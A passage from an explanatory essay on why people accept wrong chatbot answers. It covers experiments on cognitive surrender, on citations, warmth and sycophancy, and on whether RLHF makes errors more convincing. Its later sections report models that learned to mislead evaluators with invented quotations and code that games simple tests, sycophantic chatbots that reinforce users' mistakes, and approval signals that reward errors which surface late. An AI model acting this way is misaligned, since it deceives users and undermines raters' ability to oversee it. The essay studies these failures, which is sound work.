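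These participants had less freedom than most users. The researchers set time limits that made the chatbot necessary and told participants to use it. Participants' pay could be cut if they didn't take the experiment seriously. Some of the pasting may have been a sensible response to those rules.

### What following a faulty assistant costs

To measure the harm from unchecked answers, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. Shaw and Nave knew because they had planted the errors themselves. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three experiments with 1,372 participants in total, including those in a small online repeat of the first.

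The puzzles came from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an obvious answer that is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, and when it was wrong, it gave the obvious answer confidently, with a short explanation.

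In Study 1, participants without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct advice and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong advice. Participants who consulted it followed its wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

Participants followed the chatbot's wrong advice in 79.8% of consultations, but the advice caused only some of those errors. The chatbot gave the wrong answers people tend to think of by themselves, and participants working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Access to the faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, and only the 52.8% of cases in which people opened the chat can have contributed to that drop. The wrong advice therefore prevented a correct answer in about 27 of every 100 consultations. Participants followed it in about 80, so in the other 53 they would probably have been wrong anyway.

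Those 27 cases are the best evidence that people accept errors they could have caught by solving the puzzle themselves. The researchers chose at random when the chatbot would be wrong, so the people who lost a correct answer were no less able than those who worked alone. The other 53 cases could reflect inability, lack of effort or both.

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. Participants with access rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, 11.7 points higher than those without, but their accuracy, averaged over right and wrong advice, was only about 5 points higher. Participants who happened to get wrong advice on more puzzles weren't significantly less confident, so they seem to have had little sense of how often the chatbot had misled them.

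Participants who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and were more likely to follow its wrong advice. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong advice. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking consulted the chatbot less often, but when they did, they were not reliably better at rejecting wrong answers.

Study 2 tested whether people follow bad advice because they are short of time. About half of its 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle, and the rest had no limit. The time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% among people working without the chatbot. But it did not make participants consult the chatbot more, and they followed its wrong advice about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). When Shaw and Nave pooled all their experiments, however, they found that time pressure made people less likely to reject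 wrong advice and then solve the puzzle.

### Pay and feedback

Study 3 gave 238 of its 450 participants a reason to check more carefully. They received $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The other 212 received neither the bonus nor the feedback. Among participants who consulted the chatbot, the bonus and feedback raised the share of wrong advice they overrode from 20.0% to 42.3%.

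Participants with pay and feedback also followed more of the correct advice, 92.2% compared with 87.6%, so they hadn't just become more suspicious of all advice. If overriding an answer counts as flagging it as wrong, sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.3 to 1.2. People in the control group probably had some unused ability to tell good advice from bad.

The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback caused the difference, because the same people received both. Money could have made them think harder about each puzzle. Feedback could have taught them that the chatbot was often wrong, or that the obvious answer to these puzzles is usually wrong. Either lesson would help with the next puzzle even if nobody cared about the money. Separating the two effects would require four groups, one given pay, one given feedback, one given both and one given neither.

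Whether the money or the feedback produced the effect in Study 3 matters outside the laboratory. An employer can raise the stakes by holding staff responsible for mistakes in their reports. That might be enough if the money produced the effect, but probably not if the feedback did, because even when the stakes are high, most users don't learn straight away whether an answer was right; the gardener with the fig tree, for example, has to wait until spring.

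Pay alone may not be enough to make people check answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice makes people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they earn money for accuracy. Even with both pay and feedback, participants in Study 3 followed 57.7% of the wrong advice.

### Is "cognitive surrender" a new idea?

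Shaw and Nave call this behaviour *cognitive surrender*, which they define as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which a person hands over a defined part of a task but stays in charge of the reasoning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a paper on AI and mathematics, gives the calculator as an example of offloading, because it does the arithmetic while the student works out what to calculate. A student who copies a chatbot's whole solution has handed over the reasoning as well.

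A similar, older idea is *automation bias*, which the psychologists Mosier and Skitka described in 1996 as the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of one's own attention. It can lead to errors of commission, such as a pilot shutting down a healthy engine because of a false alarm, and errors of omission, such as a pilot overlooking a failing engine because no alarm sounded.

Shaw and Nave argue that automation bias refers to these specific errors, whereas surrender is a broader dependence in which people stop deliberating altogether and may come to regard the AI's reasoning as their own. The distinction is reasonable in theory. A pilot can normally tell an alarm from her own judgement, but someone who has read an AI's fluent argument may not remember which ideas were her own.

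Their experiments don't establish the distinction, though. The researchers counted a case as surrender whenever a participant followed wrong advice, and as offloading whenever a participant rejected wrong advice and got the puzzle right. By that measure, 73.2% of the cases across the experiments were surrender and 19.7% were offloading. But a participant who thought hard about the bat and the ball, settled on 10 cents and then saw the chatbot agree would count as having surrendered. A participant who copied a correct answer without reading the puzzle wouldn't count at all.

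The results of Study 3 also fit the older idea quite well. The researchers reasoned that if people's deference depends on how accurate they think the chatbot is, feedback should weaken it. Overrides of wrong advice more than doubled, as predicted, although a good deal of deference remained. The experiments measured an error of commission, which "automation bias" describes adequately. "Surrender" also implies that people stopped thinking, and testing that would require other evidence, such as how long they spent on the puzzle or whether they could explain the answer afterwards.

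### When it makes sense not to check

Shaw and Nave write that "surrender" is "not inherently irrational", and their results illustrate why. Access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25.2 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 14.3 when it was wrong. If people used another chatbot in the same way, they would do better with it than without it as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. If it was right 90% of the time, they would solve about 67% of the puzzles, compared with 45.8% on their own.

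Of course, a user who checks could do better still, but checking takes time. It is worth doing when:

error rate × chance the check finds the error × loss from the error > cost of checking

Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot for the last day she can return a $40 pair of shoes, and that chatbots get 5% of such questions wrong. If this answer is wrong, she will miss the deadline and lose the $40. She could check the shop's terms, which would reveal an error 80% of the time and take a few minutes that she values at $2. The check is worth 5% × 80% × $40 = $1.60 on average, which is less than her time is worth, so she should skip it. Checking would be worthwhile only if the error rate were above 6.25%.

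The academic researchers reasoned in much the same way, checking claims that were central to their work and letting minor ones go. The formula also offers another way to interpret the control group's behavior in Study 3. Those participants lost no money by giving wrong answers, so even a little thought may not have been worth the effort, and those who followed the chatbot may simply not have cared.

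People who are bad at recognising errors have less reason to look for them. If the shop's terms are so confusing that the shopper would spot an error only 30% of the time, a check at the 10% error rate is worth $1.20, and she should skip that one too. An observer would see only that she didn't check, even though her reason was that checking wouldn't have helped much.

Yazan and colleagues found that participants who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate than the others. This is partly because the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict, and used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question was when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The chatbot's wrong answer was 2000, the year Estonia created a legal basis for access, and the researchers' answer was 2009, when France recognised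 it as a right. A participant who searched could easily have found pages that appeared to confirm 2000. Checking would probably help more with ordinary questions, but chatbots also get fewer of those wrong.

Participants who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate. But they were no more accurate than usual on questions where they consulted more AI sources than usual, so they may have been better at research in general.

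The formula leaves out losses to other people. It can be reasonable for a writer to skip checking the year in a caption about the Marley museum, because she saves effort and loses almost nothing if the year is wrong. But a wrong year misleads everyone who reads the caption.

### Users don't know their own error rate

The case for not checking is seriously weakened because the shopper can't know whether the error rate is 5% or 10%. Published figures don't help much. Oumi's 9% error rate for AI Overviews comes from fairly hard trivia questions, while the shopper is asking about a shop's returns policy.

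She could estimate the error rate from experience, but she would be counting only the errors she had noticed. Suppose the true rate is 10% and she notices one error in five. She will think chatbots are wrong 2% of the time, which makes the check seem worth $0.64 when it is really worth $3.20. She will skip it, so she won't discover the errors that would have corrected her estimate. A person who misses most errors will therefore tend to think checking is pointless.

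Checking a few answers at random isn't enough to judge how often they are wrong. If she checks 20 answers with a method that finds 80% of errors, she will find none 19% of the time when the true error rate is 10%, and 44% of the time when it is 5%. After finding no errors, she would still know little about which rate she faces, and at $2 a check she would have spent $40, the price of the shoes. The academic who stopped after one accurate quotation had even less evidence.

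The average error rate may also be the wrong one to use when deciding whether to check an answer. A chatbot that is wrong on 5% of all questions might be wrong on 1% of easy questions and 20% of questions about a particular shop's small print. To check fewer answers without missing many errors, users have to know which kind of question they are asking. The participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment couldn't do this, since they checked right answers as often as wrong ones.

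Someone who says she has weighed whether to check an answer and decided against it has probably guessed the error rate, the most important number in that decision, and is more likely to have guessed too low than too high. This doesn't prove that people should check everything. The guess also matters less when the loss would be large. If the shopper were asking about a $4,000 deposit, a check would be worth more than $2 even at an error rate of 0.1%.

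### Rare errors are easier to miss

As models improve, each answer is less likely to be wrong, and people may become worse at catching the errors that remain. Psychologists have found this pattern in visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of suitcases, where people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Too Much of the Same* (2026), which concerns AI systems that pass some of their cases to a person, cites several of the original experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, including one in which newly trained airport screeners also missed rare targets.

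*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports the same effect among people who label images. When targets were more common, people missed a smaller share of them but raised more false alarms. In one study, individuals missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of the images contained one. Taking a majority vote among several people increased the share missed, because if each person is more likely than not to miss a target, most of the group will usually miss it.

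Part of the effect is that readers need more evidence before they object, which, as shown earlier, makes sense when errors are rare. But people searching for rare targets also give up sooner. Wolfe and Van Wert separated these two changes in 2010. A reader who gives up sooner may miss even a blatant error because she never reaches it.

It is plausible that readers of LLM answers behave the same way, but the experiments on images don't establish this. An airport screener knows what a knife looks like and has to find it, whereas a reader can read a false date without knowing that it is false, in which case looking longer won't help.

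To test the effect on LLM answers, researchers would need to give similar people the same wrong answers mixed with different numbers of right ones. Neither Shaw and Nave nor Yazan and colleagues did this. In both experiments the chatbot was wrong about half the time, far more often than current models are on most questions. If the effect carries over from images, participants were more alert than they would be at home, and they overrode more of the wrong advice (20.2% in Study 1) than they would with a chatbot that rarely makes mistakes.

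## What makes a wrong answer look right

When readers judge an answer, they usually can't see directly whether it is true, so they go by how well it is written, how sure it sounds, what reasons it gives and whether it has links. Such a feature can raise their sensitivity if right answers have it more often than wrong ones, or if it leads them to evidence that tells the two apart. If right and wrong answers have it equally often and it doesn't lead them to such evidence, it can only shift their criterion, making them more or less willing to accept any answer, right or wrong.

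### Fluency and tone

Bad writing can warn readers of an error only if a model writes worse when it is wrong. "The museum opened in 1987" and "The museum opened in 1986" are equally fluent, so a reader who takes fluency as a sign of accuracy will believe whichever one the model writes.

A confident tone has much the same effect. Like longer explanations, it raised confidence but not sensitivity in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues.

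Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested how people respond when a system shows how confident it is. As part of an experiment with 4,927 US adults, they highlighted parts of Google's AI Overviews either in orange alone, for low confidence, or in both orange and green, with green for high confidence. Highlighting lowered people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, whether the confidence shown was high or low. The researchers kept the highlighting independent of the content, so it couldn't help people find errors.

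Conversational wording may also hide errors. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Anderl and colleagues, who found that people considered information more credible in a conversation than in static text such as a Wikipedia article, and were worse at detecting inaccuracies in the conversation. People who find a text more credible will miss more errors even if they are just as able to tell true statements from false ones, so this finding alone doesn't establish whether that ability changed.

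### Explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effects of explanations and sources more thoroughly. They first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each, such as whether Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. Participants could open links in ChatGPT's replies but could not search the web themselves.

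ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and participants accepted it in 33 of them. It was wrong in 13 cases, and they accepted it in nine of those. Their confidence was about the same when they accepted a wrong answer (6.15 out of 7 on average) as when they accepted a right one (5.97).

Participants then retried the same questions with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. They changed their answer in only three of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in eight. Over both rounds, participants reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked a source. One participant accepted ChatGPT's count of the grains of rice on a Go board, then learned from a source that ChatGPT had the board's size wrong.

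Sixteen people are too few to measure these effects, so the researchers then ran a controlled experiment. They had 308 people answer eight difficult factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional LLM whose answers the researchers had prepared in advance. Theta was right on four and wrong on four. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who didn't give Theta's answer was in effect rejecting it.

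The table shows how often participants rejected Theta's answers, with the sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) that those rates imply.

| Theta's answer came with | Rejected when wrong | Rejected when right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| An explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Both | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

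Sensitivity is negative in the first row because participants rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that fewer than half of pilot participants got right, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible.

Explanations made participants accept more answers, both right and wrong. The criterion rose from 0.61 to 0.86, and the small change in sensitivity may be due to chance. Participants who received sources rejected more of the wrong answers and fewer of the right ones, so sensitivity improved while the criterion hardly changed. With both explanations and sources, sensitivity was about as high as with sources alone, but participants were nearly as ready to accept answers as with explanations alone.

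Giving explanations along with sources may still improve people's overall accuracy if the chatbot is right often enough. Participants who saw only sources answered 73.4% of questions correctly when Theta was right and 31.8% when it was wrong. Those who also saw an explanation answered 79.9% correctly when Theta was right and 23.1% when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way with other models, adding explanations would improve their overall accuracy whenever the model was right more than about 57% of the time. With a model that was right 90% of the time, people would answer about 74% of questions correctly with both sources and explanations, and 69% with sources alone.

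On average, people with sources caught more errors but were also more confident in their final answers when Theta was wrong. On those questions, confidence averaged 4.92 out of 7 with neither feature, 5.43 with sources and 5.61 with both. The share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65% with neither to 26% with both.

### Links that do not support the answer

Theta's sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so a participant who opened one could often find the right answer. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened any, and participants opened a link only 26% of the time when they had one. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link still answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Some of that difference may be because careful people open more links.

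In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of unhelpful links by letting 303 people ask ChatGPT anything they liked. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to relevant websites, while others got citations taken at random from answers to other people's questions, so an answer about the moon might come with a link about taxes.

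Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, although relevant ones raised trust further. Five citations were no more convincing than one. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and checking meant only holding the mouse over a citation to see its web address. Random citations seem to have raised trust only when participants didn't check them, since those who did check trusted the answer no more than one without citations (7.55 out of 10 compared with 7.73).

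Reference links also raised trust in Li and Aral's experiment, and broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. Ding's participants may have been more sensitive to bad citations because a web address on an unrelated subject is easy to recognise, whereas an invented reference can look relevant until someone tries to open it. Neither experiment measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones, so the evidence that sources help them do this comes only from Kim's experiment.

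In ordinary use, links in an LLM's answer probably raise users' confidence more than their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, because users hardly ever open the links and so are reassured without seeing the evidence.

### Contradictions within an answer

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered "yes" when asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share just under half.

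Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with such contradictions, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. A contradiction is a useful clue because readers can find it without outside knowledge. Participants still accepted most of these answers, perhaps because they didn't do the division or trusted the "yes" more than the numbers.

The comparison is limited because the contradictions appeared on three particular questions, which may have been easier for other reasons. Also, none of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so Kim and colleagues couldn't measure whether people would also reject a right answer because of a contradiction in its explanation. If so, noticing contradictions would help only as long as they were more common in explanations for wrong answers.

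An answer can also be consistent and false. If an AI Overview wrongly gives 1987 as the year the Marley museum opened and adds that this was six years after his death in 1981, the arithmetic is correct, which makes the error more convincing. A reader who relies on consistency will catch careless errors but miss those that fit the rest of the answer.

### Warmth

Yazan and colleagues gave some participants a warm version of the chatbot. It presented the same facts as the neutral version but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with a friendly offer to explore the topic further.

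The odds that a participant would agree with the chatbot were about 2.1 times as high with the warm version as with the neutral one when the chatbot was wrong (p = .030), and about 1.9 times as high when it was right (p = .057). The effects are almost the same size, although the second narrowly misses statistical significance. The researchers conclude that warmth increases overreliance, but the simplest explanation is that it made people more willing to agree in general, a change in criterion.

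The warm version did not significantly reduce participants' accuracy, even on the questions where it was wrong. This is possible because each question had four options, so a participant who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

### Agreement with what the user already believes

People reasonably treat agreement as evidence. Suppose a user is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and consults a model that is right on 90%, with errors unrelated to hers. When the two agree, the answer is right about 93% of the time. When they disagree, she has a reason to look further. If the model instead repeats whatever she believes, they always agree, and the answer is right only 60% of the time. She may still feel 93% sure, and no disagreement will alert her to an error.

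*Sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users, can mislead people even when every statement in an answer is true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) examines what happens when a model chooses examples that fit the user's hypothesis instead of examples that represent the world. Suppose a user is trying to guess which whole numbers from 1 to 100 fit a secret rule. She thinks only even numbers fit, but every number does. Random examples would soon include an odd number and prove her wrong, but a sycophantic model shows her only even ones.

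If she believes the examples are random, each even number is twice as likely to appear under her rule (1 in 50) as under the true rule, which every number fits (1 in 100). Five examples therefore multiply the odds in favour of her rule by 32. If she began by thinking the two rules equally likely, she is now 97% sure of the wrong one. She has reasoned correctly from true examples, so checking each of them would not reveal the problem. In the paper's experiment, participants given random examples saw numbers that fitted the true rule but violated their expectations, while those with the sycophantic model never did.

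Sycophancy can also harm practical work. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 students who knew the basics of machine learning repair two faulty programs, each with the help of a different chatbot. The researchers instructed one chatbot to support the students' mistaken ideas, while the other had no such instruction and tended to correct them. One program had learned its training data too closely and did badly on new data. A student who mistakenly thought it hadn't learned the data closely enough would ask the chatbot how to fix the opposite problem.

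Students closed an average of 49% of the gap between the faulty program's score and the best achievable score with the chatbot that corrected them, but only 5% with the sycophantic one, which was not reliably better than doing nothing. Yet 71% of the students noticed no difference between the two chatbots, and they rated both equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable.

The students also rated their confidence in 12 true-or-false statements about each program, before and after using the chatbot. The number of statements they judged correctly did not differ detectably between the chatbots. But when the researchers weighted each belief by the student's confidence in it, beliefs were clearly less accurate after students used the sycophantic chatbot. That chatbot seems to have mainly affected how firmly students held their beliefs.

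Unsurprisingly, users of the sycophantic chatbot did worse, because it gave worse advice. More importantly, most of them couldn't tell that the advice was worse. The contrast between the two chatbots was larger than it would be between ordinary ones, because a separate program that knew the solutions told both chatbots what each student had misunderstood.

Sycophancy also influences moral judgments. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 804 people read about personal disputes in which most people online had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. Participants who then read an AI response siding with the narrator considered the narrator more in the right than participants whose AI response agreed with the majority. Because the standard here is majority opinion rather than fact, it is less clear that those who followed the model made a mistake.

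Agreeable chatbots do not worsen results on every task. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 198 people wrote two emails, including a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, and revised them with feedback from one of four versions of a chatbot, ranging from one that put accuracy first to one that agreed with almost anything. The quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions. Most people already know how to write such a complaint, so they had few misconceptions for a chatbot to reinforce.

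### Does training on approval make errors harder to see?

Companies train many chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, a second program called a *reward model* learns to predict their judgments, and training adjusts the LLM to produce answers the reward model scores highly. Critics worry that this makes errors harder to see. They argue that raters miss some errors and training rewards whatever raters approve, so models may become more convincing without becoming more correct.

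The evidence that raters miss errors is strong. Besides the experiments already described, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions that a model was unsure about. Seeing the model's two most likely answers helped them when the model was right but not significantly when it was wrong, and they adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

RLHF rewards what raters approve, almost by definition. How much this matters depends on how closely approval follows correctness. Naveed and Fain tested their four chatbots with a simulated user who kept arguing for wrong answers. The accuracy-first version ended up with the right answer on 81.9% of questions, the version without special instructions on 59.6% and the most sycophantic version on 8.7%. But when 200 people discussed policy questions with the chatbots, they rated the accuracy-first version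 lowest for respect and satisfaction.

These people were discussing matters of opinion, such as whether a four-day week should be standard, rather than choosing between right and wrong answers. They may have disliked the accuracy-first chatbot's manner more than its accuracy. They also rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the version without special instructions.

GPT-4o provides more direct evidence. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to the model because it was excessively sycophantic. Bo and colleagues report that the company blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Another weakness of such ratings is that people often give them before they know how the advice turned out.

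The conclusion of the argument doesn't follow automatically, however, because a model can also win approval by being right. Suppose that a share p of its answers are right, and that raters reject a share H of the wrong ones and a share F of the right ones. The share of all answers they approve is then:

p(1 − F) + (1 − p)(1 − H)

Suppose raters reject 53% of wrong answers (H) and 35% of right ones (F). Replacing a wrong answer with a right one then adds H − F, or 0.18, approvals on average, so training would have to correct about 28 answers in every 100 to gain five approvals. If half the answers are wrong, training could gain the same five approvals by making the wrong ones convincing enough that raters reject only 43% of them.

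The worse raters are at telling right answers from wrong ones, the less a model gains by being right. If H equals F, the model gains nothing by correcting an answer. Which of the two changes training produces also depends on which is easier for the model to learn, and only experiments can settle that.

### An experiment in which errors became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared small language models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In one, the models answered questions about stories and articles of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) by choosing between two answers and arguing for their choice. In the other, they wrote programs to solve difficult problems.

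For the reading task, the researchers tried two rewards. One imitated people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models. For the programming task, the model earned the reward if its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

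Wen and colleagues then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program to judge the models' work, with more money for correct verdicts. Readers had the passage and three minutes per question. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. The researchers report the *false positive rate*, meaning the share of wrong answers that people accepted, or 100% minus the hit rate.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before RLHF | After RLHF | All mistaken verdicts, before RLHF | After RLHF |
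|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward specific to the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Evaluators' false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading questions with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on programming, while the models' answers became hardly any more correct. Greater leniency alone can't easily explain this, because lenient evaluators would also have rejected fewer right answers, offsetting much of the rise in mistaken verdicts. If half the answers were right, the figures for the general reward imply that evaluators' sensitivity fell from about 0.5 to 0.1. This estimate is rough because the researchers calculated false positives only from questions that the models got wrong both before and after training.

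The errors themselves had become harder to recognise, and the evaluators were still trying to find them. Readers used the full three minutes before and after RLHF, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

Before training, the reading model often defended wrong answers badly, for example by arguing for one option at first and ending with the other. After training, it argued more consistently and invented more persuasive evidence. On a question about open-access journals, it supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

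The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so evaluators had to rely on tests instead of reading it. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, and it was laid out clearly enough for an evaluator to find the error easily.

The researchers also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. These models gave more correct answers, and their errors misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the effect, not reinforcement learning itself.

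### The bugs in the experiment

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll re-ran the reading experiment to build on it, and noticed that each of their trained models chose the same letter, A or B, on about 98% of questions. Their post on the ICLR conference's blog track, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), traces this to two faults in the original code.

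The code cut the passages off after a few hundred tokens. The three researchers used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as insufficient. The second fault was that the reward model received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, without the passage.

Because of these faults, the model had little way to increase its reward except by being more persuasive. It usually couldn't find the right answer, so it couldn't raise p, the share of right answers. The reward model had no passage to check answers against, so its H − F was close to zero and it rewarded right answers hardly more than wrong ones. The programming experiment had a milder version of this problem. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens,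 which may have encouraged the dense programs that evaluators found hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues then corrected the reading experiment with the general reward. They gave the whole passage to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which handles much longer texts, and had it reason step by step. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. In the corrected one, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose too. They found no sign that the model was gaining reward at the expense of correctness.

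Their results only partly support their claim that the missing text caused the entire original effect. In a further run, they kept the new model and the step-by-step reasoning but went back to the truncated passages and to a reward model that was given no passage. Accuracy barely rose above guessing, so the missing text clearly prevented the model from learning to answer correctly. But accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, whereas it had in the original experiment, so the change of model or of reasoning method must explain part of the difference.

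The re-examination has acknowledged limits. It corrected only one of the three experiments, partly because each run occupied eight powerful processors for about three days, and it didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators. The corrected model was still wrong on 28% of questions, and nobody has measured whether people find those errors harder to catch than the ones it made before training. The new results contradict the finding that RLHF failed to make the model more correct, but they don't test the finding that its remaining errors became more convincing.

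The original researchers replied that the limited information was part of the design. They argued that human raters often have no time to read a long document, and that judges in earlier experiments hadn't seen the full passages either. They added that truncation is common in training, especially at companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories.

This is a fair description of some training, but it doesn't justify the paper's broader claim. The paper presents its method as standard practice without mentioning that the reward model lacked the passage. The paper's human evaluators did have the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it was supposed to imitate. Raters' lack of time also doesn't explain why the model being trained couldn't read the text it had to answer questions about.

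Despite the bugs, real people did miss more of the model's errors after this training. The experiment shows only that a model can learn to produce convincing errors when its training gives it little chance of being right and little reward for it. The increases of 24.1 and 18.3 points are not good estimates of how RLHF affects commercial models. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on users' ratings.

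Training could also make errors harder to spot without teaching the model to persuade anyone. Suppose a model makes 20 errors in 100 answers, and raters catch 10 of them. Training removes eight of the errors that raters catch and none of those they miss. The model now makes 12 errors and raters catch two, so the share they catch has fallen from 50% to 17%. Wen and colleagues saw something like this in programming, where the trained model made fewer of the common mistakes that evaluators usually look for first. Users of such a model would be better off overall, but they would find a smaller share of the remaining errors.

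## Errors that come to light after the feedback has been given

Raters can also approve a wrong answer because its consequences haven't appeared yet. A gardener might give a thumbs-up in October to a chatbot's answer that her young fig tree will survive the winter. If the tree dies, she will know by spring that the answer was wrong, but the company will already have recorded her rating.

The feedback window, in which a company can still record or use a user's rating or correction, seldom has a fixed end, but in practice it mostly ends with the conversation. A user may be able to reopen an old conversation and rate an answer in it, but few people are likely to do so months later.

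Users notice some errors before they give feedback. In *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) studied conversations in which users recognised an error immediately. One user asked ChatGPT for a laptop's driver page, got one wrong link after another and replied, "wrong again. I have to find it myself."

Other errors come to light only after the user has given feedback. Erdal mentions a municipal report in Tromsø, Norway, that was supposed to provide the facts for closing eight schools. It cited eleven sources that did not exist, and its authors later admitted relying on ChatGPT. Invented precedents appear in court documents so often that a public database now tracks them, with several hundred cases by late 2025. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, a faulty program passed all of the evaluator's own tests, so a user could also have approved it and found the faults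 weeks later.

Some errors come to light late because the user didn't check the answer, and others because no check could have settled the question at the time. A lawyer can look up a precedent before filing it, so if a judge is the first to notice that it doesn't exist, the lawyer missed an error that checking would have caught. A gardener who asked a chatbot about her fig tree in October could have improved her odds by reading up on figs, but she couldn't have known what would happen to her tree. Both may have given the chatbot a thumbs-up before the error came to light.

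Many errors never come to light. Someone who wrongly dates the Marley museum to 1987 in a caption may never be corrected, and a gardener whose fig tree dies after following wrong advice may blame the soil. Al-Sibai, in *GPT-5 Is Making Huge Factual Errors, Users Say*, quotes a user who wondered how often they "just accept the wrong information as truth". Ratings can't show how often this happens, because users don't mark an answer down for an error they haven't noticed.

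### A worse model with a better rating

Suppose users approve every answer unless they have found an error in it. If a share e of answers is wrong, and a share d of those errors shows before the rating, the share of answers they approve is:

approval = 1 − e × d

This is the approval formula from the discussion of RLHF, with a hit rate of d and no false alarms. The table applies it to two imaginary models.

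| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers (e) | 10% | 20% |
| Errors that show before the rating (d) | 80% | 20% |
| Approval at the time (1 − e × d) | 92% | 96% |
| Approval if every error had shown (1 − e) | 90% | 80% |
| Approved answers that are wrong | 2.2% | 16.7% |

Model B makes twice as many errors but gets the better rating. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because the problem is bias rather than chance. It would only make the company more certain that B is better.

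Annoyed users may be more likely to leave a rating, but that doesn't help much either. If 10% of users who have found an error rate the answer, but only 2% of the others do, approval falls to about 70% for A and 83% for B, so B still comes out ahead.

Two models could differ in d because one makes more convincing errors, or because people use them for different things. Programmers who run their code straight away will find many errors before they rate the answer, while gardeners will find few. A company can remove the second cause by assigning users to the models at random, so that both get the same mix of tasks. The models could still differ in how soon their errors show on the same task.

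Training on approval can therefore reward errors that come to light later, just as it can reward more convincing errors. If Model A's errors took as long to come to light as Model B's, its approval would rise from 92% to 98%, even though it would make just as many errors.

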